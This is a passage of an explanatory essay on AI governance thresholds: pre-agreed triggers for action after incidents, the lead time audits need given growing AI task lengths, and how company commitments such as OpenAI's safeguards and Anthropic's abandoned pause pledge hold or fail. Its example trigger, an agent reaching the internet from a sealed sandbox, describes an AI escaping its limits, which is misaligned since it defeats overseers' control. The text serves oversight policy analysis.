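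After an incident, people lose time arguing about whether it is serious enough to act on. They can avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand which observation would trigger which action. To be useful, the trigger needs to be something people can check, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed sandbox. They also need to agree on who must act, what they must stop and what would allow a restart. As a small example, OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

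If the response takes a long time to prepare, the threshold has to be much lower than the danger. Suppose legislators want audits to be running before AI can do tasks that take a person three months, or about 500 working hours. If the audits begin 18 months after the law passes and task length doubles every four months, the law has to pass when AI can do tasks of about 22 hours:

500/2^4.5 ≈ 22

The strongest model METR tested in March could do tasks of at least 16 hours. If the four-month trend held, AI passed 22 hours by about May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators who wait for a dramatic incident may therefore be too late for a measure this slow, but they could still use a faster one, such as an emergency order.

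A threshold can change what a company does without stopping development. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release for a model with critical hacking ability. OpenAI placed Astra in this category and began releasing it only after adding safeguards, but the company decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

Companies can also abandon their thresholds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo's work suggests that a commitment is likely to last if keeping it remains the best choice at every later stage, as it does for a regulator keeping to their speed limit. Anthropic's pledge did not meet this condition, because the company no longer saw a point in stopping alone. A threshold that binds every large developer at once would remove that reason for breaking it. A company could also make its threshold harder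 to abandon by giving outside evaluators the right to announce when a model has crossed it.
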